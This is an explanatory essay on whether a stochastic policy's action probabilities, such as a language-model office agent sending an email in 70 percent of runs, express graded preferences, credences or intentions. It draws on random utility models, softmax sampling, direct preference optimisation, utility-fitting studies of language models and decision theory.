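# Whether a stochastic policy's action probabilities express intentions or graded preferences

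## What could it mean that a system takes an action seventy percent of the time?

A stochastic policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. A deterministic policy, by contrast, gives a single action for each situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are stochastic policies in ordinary use, so a model given the same instructions twice may do two different things. People and animals vary in the same way. Konovalova and Pachur, in *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, treat it as a basic fact that an organism facing the same evidence will not always make the same choice.

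We usually explain an agent's actions by its desires, beliefs and intentions. A seventy percent probability of acting does not clearly correspond to any of these. It might measure how strongly the system favours the action or how unsure the system is, or it might describe a plan to randomise. It might also not describe any psychological state in the system.

A single example will help. An office agent, a language model with access to someone's mail, has drafted a reply to a client. It must either send the email now or wait for its user to confirm, and its instructions leave room for both. An engineer restarts it a hundred times from exactly the same state, with the same instructions, mailbox and draft. It sends in 70 runs and waits in 30. (A hundred runs fix the underlying probability only loosely. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a policy whose true figure was 65 or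 75 percent could easily produce this count. Nothing here depends on the difference, and the figure can stand as exactly 0.7.)

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests decisions of this sort by examining whether models can distinguish cases that merely contain visible uncertainty from cases where they must intervene before going on. On a set of 4,320 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.57 percent of single decisions, but it got every decision right in only 65.00 percent of the groups of six. Those percentages count successes across different prompts, whereas the office agent's 70 percent counts outcomes when one prompt is repeated. A model that is right 93 percent of the time may be consistently right on most prompts and consistently wrong on a few.

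### How a language model arrives at an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network takes in the text so far, "So long and thanks for", and computes a score for every token that could come next: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

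The program around the network then generates a random number and uses it to pick a token. In Jurafsky and Martin's description, the program picks according to these probabilities. One way is to lay the four shares end to end between 0 and 1 and choose the token whose share contains the number, so 0.20 yields "all" and 0.60 yields "the". The program adds the token to the text, the network computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end.

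The network computes the distribution, and a separate random number generator makes the draw. The network then receives the chosen token as part of the text, but never the random number. If the engineer fixes the generator's starting value, the agent will do the same thing every time given the same input, apart from small hardware irregularities. An operator can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax.

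None of this mentions emails. An email goes out when a complete stretch of output amounts to a send command, and many different stretches do. The probability of any one of them is the product of its token probabilities, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets it out. To get from there to the probability of an action, one has to add up every output that counts as that action. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) does this by grouping all complete outputs that decode to the same action, and it splits the probability of an output into two factors:

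p(y | s) = p(a | s) × p(y | s, a)

Here s is the situation, y the output and a the action. The first factor is the action probability, and the second is the probability of that particular wording given the action. Suppose the office agent issues the send command straight away with probability 0.40, after a line of explanation with probability 0.25, and after a second look at the draft with probability 0.05. Its action probability for sending is the sum, 0.70, though the most likely single output has a probability of only 0.40.

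Researchers use the word "policy" at different levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the distribution over next tokens, so a language model is already a policy in that sense. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) applies it to the probability of an action in the environment given an observation, and ties the text generator to particular generation settings. The email example needs this broader usage, because the action that matters is the email rather than the first token the agent produces. The office agent's 0.7 is therefore a property of the network, its sampling settings and the software that interprets its output, taken together.

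### Preference, credence and intention

An agent that prefers sending to waiting favours sending when it can do either, and this preference explains its choice. A bare preference only ranks the options. A graded preference also includes how strongly the agent favours one option over another, which matters when it has to make trade-offs. A small risk of annoying the client will stop an agent that slightly prefers sending, but not one that strongly prefers it.

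A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 for certain falsehood and 1 for certain truth. Credences explain why agents bet, take precautions and ask questions. An agent whose credence that the user has approved the draft is 0.7 has a reason to check, and at 0.99 it has much less reason. When someone asks a model how sure it is and it writes "seventy percent", that answer is generated text, which is easy to confuse with a credence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes such figures as a separate channel from the probabilities with which the model produces its answers.

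An intention is a settled plan to do something. It explains what an agent does after deciding. For example, an agent that intends to send an email attaches the file, notes a date for following up, and does not reconsider whether to send it every time it rereads the draft. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse intention and whether it comes in degrees.

They also disagree about whether language models have any such states. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey views on attributing beliefs or desires to a model, ranging from the view that it is a mistake, to the view that it is a useful fiction, to the view that it is literally warranted. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which let us discuss how a state guides behavior before settling whether it is a genuine belief or desire.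 Whether or not the system has genuine preferences, if something in it plays the role of one, we can still ask whether 0.7 measures it.

Technical papers use the words "preferred" and "intention" for properties of a model's output probabilities. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines a model's preferred action at a given point in its reasoning as the action with the highest probability if the model had to answer at that point. *Intention Collapse* (2026) defines "intention entropy" as the spread of the next-token distribution just before the model begins to write, and cautions that it is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty over answers. For example, an agent that was certain to send, but equally likely to open with either of two words, would have one bit of intention entropy. These definitions are useful for measurement, but they cannot establish that the agent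 favours the most probable action.

### Six readings of the figure

Someone who asks what the 70 percent says about the office agent has at least six answers to choose from.

- Error around a settled preference. The agent simply prefers to send, and the 30 waits are slips somewhere between the preference and the act.
- Graded preference. The agent favours sending by a certain margin, and the frequency measures the margin. Had it favoured sending more, it would have sent in 80 or 90 runs.
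- Uncertainty. The agent is unsure of something that bears on the choice, such as whether the user has already approved the draft, and the split in its conduct reflects its credence.
- A mixture of settled dispositions. Every run has a definite leaning, in some runs towards sending and in others towards waiting. Seventy percent is how often the first leaning turns up, and says nothing about its strength.
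- A mixed intention. The agent has an all-out intention, and what it intends is to randomise, sending with probability 0.7 and waiting with probability 0.3. A tax office that picks returns for audit by lot has a plan of this kind.
- A partial intention. The agent intends to send the email, but only to some degree, which is more than not intending it and less than having settled on it.

Several of these readings have counterparts in research on living things. Konovalova and Pachur trace variable choice to noise in how the organism processes information, uncertainty in its environment, and slips in carrying out its choice. They also describe organisms that benefit from varying their behavior, such as prey that flees unpredictably. All of these could produce the same frequency, so we can't tell from a count of 70 in 100 alone which reading is right. More than one may apply, since an agent can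 be unsure and also slip. All six may also be wrong about a given system. Perhaps the model learned from texts that went one way more often than the other in situations like this one, and it reproduces that proportion with no attitude behind it.

### The policy and the run

An attitude in the office agent could belong either to the policy, which is the standing rule that assigns the probabilities, or to the run, which is one complete output drawn from the policy, including any reasoning and later steps. The agent's run alternates between what the model writes and what the environment returns. It begins with the task, continues with a mailbox search, the results and a draft, and ends with either a send command or a question to the user. The 0.7 belongs to the policy, since a finished run has either sent the email or not.

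Chalmers argues that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. This entity is much more like a run than like the policy. If he is right, the hundred restarts produced a hundred short-lived quasi-agents, and 0.7 is a statistic about them as a group. Someone who ascribes the attitude to the policy must explain how a rule that never itself sends anything can prefer or intend to send.

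The distinction can be measured, because one can also estimate the probability of sending partway through a run. One agent's reasoning might always end at the same point, with a 0.7 probability of sending. Another's might conclude in 70 runs of 100 that an earlier message from the user counts as approval, after which it sends with probability 0.99, and in the other 30 that it does not, after which it sends with probability 0.02. Overall, this second agent sends with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, which is 0.699. The engineer could not tell the two agents apart by counting how often they send, even though the first agent's action is undecided until the last draw and the second's is nearly settled by its reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked such probabilities through 1,276 decisions. On average, the action the model eventually took had a probability of 0.35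 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the final quarter.

### What depends on the reading

Whoever runs the office agent will want to know what to do about the 30 waits or the 70 sends. The sensible remedy and the behaviour to expect when circumstances change both depend on the reading.

Suppose the stakes rise because the draft will now go to four hundred clients instead of one. On the simplest account of error, which Konovalova and Pachur call the trembling hand, a slip is equally likely however far apart the options are in value. The agent should then still send the draft in 70 percent of runs, or in 30 percent if the higher stakes have reversed its preference. It should not settle at 55 percent. A graded preference would produce intermediate rates like that, because the frequency of sending would vary with the difference in value between the options. An agent with a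 mixed intention would keep the same odds until it had a reason to choose new ones.

Another way to tell the readings apart is to give the agent new information. If the user's written approval is added to the mailbox, an agent that was unsure about approval should send nearly every time. An agent that never doubted the approval, and leaned towards sending because it favours promptness, should hardly change. If the runs come from a mixture of settled dispositions, the engineer would do better to look for what determines which disposition appears in a given run, perhaps a sentence early in the reasoning after which the agent almost always waits.

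Experimenters can vary the stakes with some precision. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents decisions to models in three forms: a stated probability above which to act, stated costs for the two kinds of mistake, and a bet with stated payoffs. The numbers match, so an agent maximising expected utility would treat all three alike. A threshold of 33 percent, for example, corresponds to counting a wrongful failure to act as twice as bad as a wrongful act, and to a bet at 2:1. In the office example, an agent with credence 0.7 that the user has approved should send the email if waiting needlessly is twice as bad as sending by mistake, because the threshold is then one in three. It should wait if its instructions are to send only above 90 percent. If an agent's waits are mere slips, how often it sends does not indicate the threshold at which its behaviour should change.

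If an operator lowers the sampling temperature, the same network might send in 95 runs of 100. The operator has removed some noise if the waits were errors, or overridden the agent's intention if it was mixed. On the graded reading, either the agent now favours sending more strongly, although its weights and scores have not changed, or the strength of its preference cannot be read directly from the frequency. A similar difficulty arises for credence. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that agreement across repeated trials is an unreliable measure of a model's confidence, because user-controlled settings such as temperature distort it.

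## When do choice probabilities measure strength of preference?

The graded reading treats the office agent's 70 percent as a measure of how much more it values sending than waiting. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) trace this idea in the study of people from Gustav Fechner's work in 1860, through L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959), to the random utility models economists now use to estimate preferences. People make more errors when two options are close in value, so their error rate is evidence of how far apart the values are. A single choice shows only which option ranks higher, as Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference*.

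### From values to probabilities

Thurstone's model supposes that the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next. The agent compares the values as they stand at that moment and always takes the better option. Suppose sending has an average value of μ_send and waiting an average of μ_wait, and each fluctuates around its average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If they fluctuate independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

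P(send) = Φ((μ_send − μ_wait) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In Luce's model, each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Weights of 7 for sending and 3 for waiting give the office agent's split. The ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the agent could also forward the draft to a colleague, and forwarding had a weight of 10, the agent would forward in 50 percent of runs, send in 35 percent and wait in 15 percent. The ratio of sending to waiting would still be 7 to 3.

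Luce's rule turns out to follow from a model of Thurstone's type with a different shape of noise. Write the momentary utility of option i as

U_i = u_i + τε_i

where u_i is fixed, τ sets the size of the noise, and ε_i is a fresh, independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. Statisticians use this distribution for the largest of many random quantities, and its formula is simple: a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

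Let Δ be the gap u_send − u_wait, and suppose that the noise on sending comes out at x. Sending then wins if the noise on waiting falls below x + Δ/τ, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − Δ/τ)). To get the overall probability of sending, multiply this by the density of x, which is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate over every x. The substitution t = exp(−x) makes the integral easy:

P(send) = ∫ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

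Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u_send/τ) gives the softmax:

P(send) = exp(u_send/τ) / (exp(u_send/τ) + exp(u_wait/τ))

Each further option adds one more exponential to the denominator. The exponentials are Luce's weights.

Language models pick tokens by a softmax, so the derivation applies to them directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the network's scores as the fixed utilities and the sampling temperature as τ. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but researchers can record an open model's utilities directly.

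This representation does not by itself support the graded reading, because the logarithms of any set of positive probabilities can serve as utilities. A program that simulates a biased coin by softmax also has "utilities" for heads and tails, which differ by 0.85 if the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster accept that the architecture does not guarantee stable preferences, so they test whether the scores stay consistent from one menu to another.

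They also restrict the model to one-token answers. The office agent reasons before it acts, and its 0.7 is a sum over many different outputs. In the earlier example, the agent's reasoning ends with a 0.99 probability of sending in 70 runs of 100 and a 0.02 probability in the other 30. If its final choice comes down to one token, the gap between the scores is about 4.6 in the first group of runs and −3.9 in the second. A probability of 0.7 would correspond to a gap of about 0.85, which occurs in neither group.

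### What a 70:30 split fixes

Solving the softmax for the gap gives Δ/τ = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In Thurstone's model, Φ reaches 0.7 at 0.524, so the gap between the averages is 0.524 × √2, or about 0.74 standard deviations. Both numbers are ratios of a value gap to an amount of noise. An agent with a gap of 1 and a τ of 1.18 sends in 70 percent of runs, and so does an agent with a gap of 100 and a τ of 118. We therefore can't tell from the frequency alone whether the agent has a weak preference and little noise or a strong preference and a lot of noise.

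Researchers who fit such models must therefore choose a unit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) collects 12,500 comparisons among 500 items from a language model and fits Thurstone's model with the standard deviation set to 1 for every item. This convention is legitimate and makes the items comparable with each other. But if the fitted values are more spread out for one language model than for another, the reason could be larger differences in value or less noise.

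The same ambiguity explains why the graded reading and the error reading can share one formula. Someone who regards the 30 waits as errors can take u to be the agent's settled valuation and ε to be a slip in comparing the options. Someone who thinks the preference itself fluctuates can take U to be what the agent wants at that moment. Slips become rarer as the gap in u widens, just as a graded preference requires, so the two readings predict the same frequencies in every menu.

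The trembling hand is a different kind of error, because its slips are equally common at every gap. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, allow for both kinds at once. In their model the agent tosses a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows the softmax, so that

P(send) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−Δ))

with the gap measured in units of the noise. If α is 0 and the gap is 0.85, the agent sends in 70 percent of runs. If α is 0.6 and the gap is enormous, it also sends in 70 percent of runs, 30 from the coin and 40 from a preference that never wavers.

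More menus help, especially if they include a quantity that can serve as a scale. Buchanan and Foster use money. Their example prompt offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and portfolio B, with 12 and 20 percent. They value a portfolio at its expected return minus λ times its average squared return, where λ measures aversion to risk. The average squared return is the variance plus the square of the expected return, so it is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B. An agent is indifferent between the two at a λ of about 1.67 and prefers A at higher values.

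Two agents can both choose A 70 percent of the time but differ in how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the first has a λ of 1.8, so that A's advantage is worth about half a percentage point of return, and has little noise. The second has a λ of 3, an advantage worth about 5.6 percentage points, and roughly ten times as much noise. If B's expected return rises to 15 percent, the first agent's rate of choosing A should fall to 17 percent, and the second's only to 68 percent. Comparing choices across the two menus therefore distinguishes the agents and gives the strength of each preference in percentage points of return, provided that λ and the noise stay the same from menu to menu.

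### Training against a reference model

The softmax has another source that involves no noisy comparison of values. Developers often train a language model with a reward, a number that scores each output, while penalising it for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty as a way to keep the model where the reward is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. For a given prompt, training aims to maximise

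Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over outputs y, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, and β sets how heavily departures count.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

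β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimisation, on this identity. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trained the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation writes the reward in terms of the policy and the reference, and trains the policy directly on people's choices. The calculation uses only the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels and the method recovers a reward only up to an amount that can differ from prompt to prompt. It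 therefore gives no basis for saying that sending one email is worth more than sending another. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same closed form as the key idea behind the method.

If the reward depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it words it, the result carries over from outputs to actions:

ln(P(send)/P(wait)) = ln(P_ref(send)/P_ref(wait)) + (r_send − r_wait)/β

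A policy's log odds are its starting log odds plus the shift produced by the reward, so very different combinations of the two can give the same log odds. In all three training histories in the table, the office agent ends up sending in 70 percent of runs. The last column shows the split that training would have produced with the same rewards and half the penalty.

| Reference model, send:wait | Reward for sending minus reward for waiting | Trained policy | Trained policy with β halved |
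|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | +0.85β | 70:30 | 84:16 |
| 70:30 | 0 | 70:30 | 70:30 |
| 90:10 | −1.35β | 70:30 | 38:62 |

Only the first history fits the graded reading. There, the reference model gave both actions equal probability, and the 70:30 split comes entirely from a higher reward for sending. In the second, both actions earned the same reward, and the agent kept the odds it began with, which may reflect proportions in the text it learned from. In the third, waiting earned the higher reward, but the penalty stopped training when the agent had moved only part of the way towards it, so the agent is still more likely to choose the action with the lower reward.

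So we can infer something about the reward from the 0.7 only if we know β and the reference model's probability for the same action, and only if training came close to the optimum. In practice, training may stop well short of it. If some ways of sending earned far more than others, exp(r/β) also has to be averaged over all the reference model's wordings, and a few high-scoring wordings can raise the probability of sending as a whole. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the action with the highest reward, so a 70:30 split would mean that the rewards were tied or that training had not finished.

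β also breaks the link between the agent's probabilities and people's preferences. The standard model of how people compare two answers, the Bradley–Terry model, is the two-option softmax again. If 70 percent of raters favour sending, it assigns sending a reward 0.85 higher. Starting from an even-handed reference, a β of 1 produces an agent that sends in 70 percent of runs. A β of 0.1 produces one that sends in 99.98 percent, though the raters have not changed their minds. The raters' 70 percent need not measure a margin either, since it could come from 70 people who firmly favour sending and 30 who firmly favour waiting.

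Even a correct estimate of the reward gap may not measure the agent's strength of preference, because developers used the reward to shape the agent, and the agent may not share the evaluation. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, makes the general point that utilities in a decision model can be, but need not be, the agent's own. An engineer may define them just to get an artifact to perform a task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, likewise warn against conflating the reward models used in training with a language model's own values, which they look for in its choices.

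### Utilities fitted to sampled choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Most experiments presented each pair in both orders and drew ten answers per order at a temperature of 1. Twenty answers estimate a pair's choice frequency only to within about ten percentage points, so the method depends on pooling many pairs. The researchers fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average and variance, and chose new pairs whose fitted averages were close.

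The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices, and did so more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. Larger models also chose the same outcome more consistently across repeated answers and both orders of the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports part of this with a more demanding design, in which 20 models chose between tasks that they then had to perform. It found that the coherence and strength of their preferences rose with capability.

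The rise in strength is harder to interpret than the rise in coherence. A more capable model might have stronger preferences between tasks, or it might compare them with less noise. Either would move its choice frequencies towards 0 and 1.

Choice frequencies also depend on the order in which the options are listed. An agent that always sends when "send" comes first, and sends 40 percent of the time when it comes second, averages 70 percent across the two orders. Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model lacked a clear favourite, it often gave the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" both times when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and counted it as 50:50. Their utilities then predicted held-out choices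 markedly better.

The GPT-4o example is persuasive, and it also yields a rough price for the car without using any frequencies. But averaging over option order can hide a preference as well as reveal indifference. Suppose a model scores sending 0.85 higher than the alternative, and adds 3 to the score of whichever option comes first. It will send 98 percent of the time when sending comes first and 10 percent when it comes second, for an average of 54 percent, which looks almost like indifference. Buchanan and Foster estimate the position bias as a separate constant in the score gap, which would recover the 0.85 if the bias is the same in every menu. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a similar problem in people, whose rules of thumb shift error rates even when the strength of preference stays the same.

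### The objection that the fit assumes its result

A sceptic can object that all these studies assume from the start that choice probabilities reflect graded preferences. The fitting procedure assumes that choices come from values plus noise, so it returns values whatever the data. If the choices were coin flips, options that happened to win more flips would get higher utilities, and a plot of the same flips against the fitted differences in utility could show a smooth rise that looks just like strength of preference.

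Held-out choices can test whether fitted utilities capture more than noise, since utilities fitted to one set of coin flips cannot predict the next set. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires its fits to pass this test before using them. All 28 fits, each for one model and one domain of outcomes, predicted more than 85 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear predictors to recover utilities from the networks' internal activity, and for large models these did nearly as well as the direct fit. Something in these models' choices evidently carries over from one pair to another.

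However, only an order may carry over. Mazeika and colleagues reduce each held-out frequency to a winner before scoring the prediction, so a 51:49 split counts the same as a 99:1 split. An agent with a fixed ranking might choose the higher-ranked of any two options exactly 70 percent of the time. Its ranking would predict every held-out winner, but its frequencies would contain no information about how strongly it prefers one option to another. High accuracy on winners therefore shows that the choices are not arbitrary, but not that 70 percent means a smaller preference than 90 percent.

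A test of whether choice frequencies measure margins of preference has to predict the frequencies themselves. Suppose the office agent sends rather than waits in 70 percent of runs, and waits rather than deletes the draft in 70 percent of runs. If both figures measure margins on a single scale, the margin of sending over deleting should be the sum of the other two. The odds of sending rather than deleting should then be 49 to 9, a probability of 84 percent. Thurstone's equal-variance model gives almost the same figure, 85 percent. The agent with the trembling hand would still send in 70 percent of runs. The graded reading can therefore be refuted, but only with data from several menus.

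Chawla and colleagues ran tests closer to this. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, order and labels. If the answers came from one scale with equal noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order constant.

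Random utility models can break the rule when some options are noisier than others, as Mazeika and colleagues allow, so Chawla and colleagues go too far in stating that all such models obey it. If A has an average utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, while B averages 0.2 and C averages 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then B beats C 92 percent of the time and A beats B 52 percent, but A beats C only 54 percent. Cycles are more damaging, because with independent, normally distributed noise the option with the higher average wins more than half the time whatever the variances, so no cycle is possible. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

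Their own explanation is that a model answers from different orderings on different occasions, each of them internally consistent. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings matched or beat a single scale at predicting choice frequencies on held-out pairs, as measured by prediction error. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and cities. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture consisted entirely or almost entirely of one ordering.

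If a model's choices come from a mixture of orderings, how often it picks an option may not show how strongly it prefers that option. In the city task, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, with a combined weight of 41 percent, rank Denver third of the 50 cities, almost level with New York. Its dominant ordering ranks Denver 41st. Against a city from the middle of the list, Denver would win easily under the first two orderings and lose easily under the dominant one. A single scale fitted to those choices would place the two cities close together, though the model hardly ever treats them as close. The office agent's 70 percent could likewise be the share of runs in which an ordering that ranks sending first prevails. Chawla and colleagues concede that correlated noise could produce the same patterns as a mixture, and that no evidence beyond the choices themselves yet confirms that the orderings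 are real.

Buchanan and Foster reached a compatible result with a different method. They had twelve models choose between portfolios by producing a single token. The models ranked the portfolios consistently and nearly always favoured one that offered more return for less risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. The strength of their preferences was less stable than the order. Moving an option to another place on the menu could change its score. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two could change the gap between them, which Luce's rule forbids. These changes usually didn't alter the order unless the options were nearly equal to begin with. A 70:30 split is fairly near to equal, so such irrelevant changes can reverse the favourite.

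If a fitted margin measures strength of preference, it should also predict how a model behaves outside the questionnaire. The evidence on this is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested effort instead. It told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition, then compared their work for outcomes in the top third of their own fitted ranking with their work for outcomes in the bottom third. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, it reports that preferences which predicted the models' choices well failed to act as incentives.

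## When do the probabilities express uncertainty?

The office agent could be unsure about the facts, such as whether the user has already approved the draft. It could know the facts but be unsure which act is best, because it cannot tell whether this user prefers a prompt reply or a cautious one. It could also be unsure what it is about to do.

Uncertainty does not by itself make behaviour random. Suppose the agent's credence that the user has approved the draft is 0.7, and that sending without approval is as bad as waiting needlessly. An agent that maximises expected utility will then send with probability 1, not 0.7, because sending is the better choice at any credence above one half. For the 70 percent action probability to express uncertainty, some further mechanism has to turn credences into frequencies.

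### A posterior over policies

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is such a mechanism. The agent gives each hypothesis about its situation a probability, then updates these probabilities on the evidence to get its posterior. It draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. If its posterior probability that the user has approved is 0.7, it sends in 70 percent of runs.

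In a one-off decision, sampling is worse than maximising. An agent that always sends is wrong 30 percent of the time. An agent that samples is wrong whenever it sends without approval or waits despite having it, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. Sampling helps when the agent will face the same choice again and learn from the results, because it keeps trying options that may turn out to be best. The office agent learns nothing between restarts, so it would gain nothing by sampling, though it might have learned to sample in a setting where doing so was useful.

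A posterior sampler's action probabilities also don't depend on how much is at stake. Whether the draft goes to one client or four hundred, sending is best if the user has approved and waiting is best otherwise, so the agent still sends in 70 percent of runs.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, applies the idea to whole policies. The agent holds a probability p(π) for each deterministic policy π, and the probability of an action is the total probability of the policies that prescribe it:

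P(a | s) = Σ p(π) × [π(s) = a]

Here π(s) is the action that π prescribes in situation s. The sum runs over all the policies, and the bracket is 1 if π(s) is a and 0 otherwise. Suppose the office agent gives probability 0.7 to the policy "send as soon as the draft is ready" and 0.3 to "wait until the user confirms". Before the user confirms, its probability of sending is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Afterward, both policies prescribe sending, so the probability is 1. Both policies are deterministic, so the 0.7 comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which one is right.

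Whether the agent draws a policy once or draws again for each decision matters when a situation comes up more than once. If the agent handles two similar drafts in one run and keeps to the policy it drew, it sends both with probability 0.7 and neither with probability 0.3. If it draws again for the second draft, it sends both with probability 0.49.

Tolpin gives an example in which the difference affects even the first choice. One action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing, and half the time it returns the agent to where it started. He weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return, which gives weight e to the policy that takes the reward and weight 1 to the policy that never does. The agent therefore takes the reward with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73. He compares this with an agent trained to maximise its return plus a bonus for spreading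 out its choices. That agent draws a new action on every visit, so returning gives it another chance at both the reward and the bonus. It takes the reward on its first choice with probability 0.55.

It is less clear that Tolpin's probabilities express uncertainty. An ordinary posterior comes from updating on evidence, whereas his weights come from expected returns in an environment he assumes is known. Two policies get weights of 0.7 and 0.3 if their returns differ by 0.85, the same gap the softmax gave for a graded preference. He describes the distribution as uncertainty about the agent's preferences, but also writes that a small difference in return expresses a weak preference. For a single choice, the mathematics is the same under either description.

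### Credences about one's own acts

An agent that is still deliberating may not know what it will do. Brian Skyrms built a theory of rational choice on this uncertainty in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). As Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation*, the theory represents an agent's indecision by a probability for each available act. At each stage, the agent calculates the expected utility of every act and compares it with the average expected utility, weighted by its current probabilities. It may raise an act's probability only if that act is better than the average, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. Deliberation ends at an equilibrium, where further calculation would not change the probabilities.

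Harper illustrates this with a player who must comply with a threat or defy it. Complying is worth 0.5 for certain. Defying is worth 1 if the opponent backs down and 0 if the opponent carries out the threat. The player starts by giving each act a probability of 0.5, then at every stage updates these probabilities and recalculates how likely the opponent is to back down. The probability of defying climbs from 0.5 through 0.55, 0.62 and 0.72 towards 1. An agent forced to act at the 0.72 stage would not have finished deliberating. Harper suggests reading the probabilities at that stage as the best estimate of what the agent would do if it had to choose then.

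Some deliberations never reach certainty. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) discusses Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he is very probably not a psychopath, so pressing looks good. But he thinks that if he presses, there is a 90 percent chance he is one. Once he is sure he will press, the expected value of pressing is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets the decision. Once he is sure he won't, he has no reason to think he is a psychopath, and pressing looks good again.

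The way out, for Arntzenius, is for Johnny to end his deliberation with an intermediate credence that he will press. Pressing and not pressing are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. Since that credence is 0.9 times his credence that he will press, he must give pressing a probability of about 0.10. (The paper prints 10/110, about 0.09, at which pressing would still be slightly better.)

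An office agent could end up at 0.7 in the same way. Suppose sending is worth 7 if the draft is sound and −13 if it contains a mistake, and waiting is worth 0. The agent knows it tends to send when it has read carelessly, so it puts the chance of a mistake at 0.5 if it sends and 0 if it waits. If its credence that it will send is 0.7, the chance of a mistake is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and sending is worth 7 × 0.65 − 13 × 0.35 = 0, the same as waiting. Waiting is better if the agent is more confident than this that it will send, and sending is better if it is less confident.

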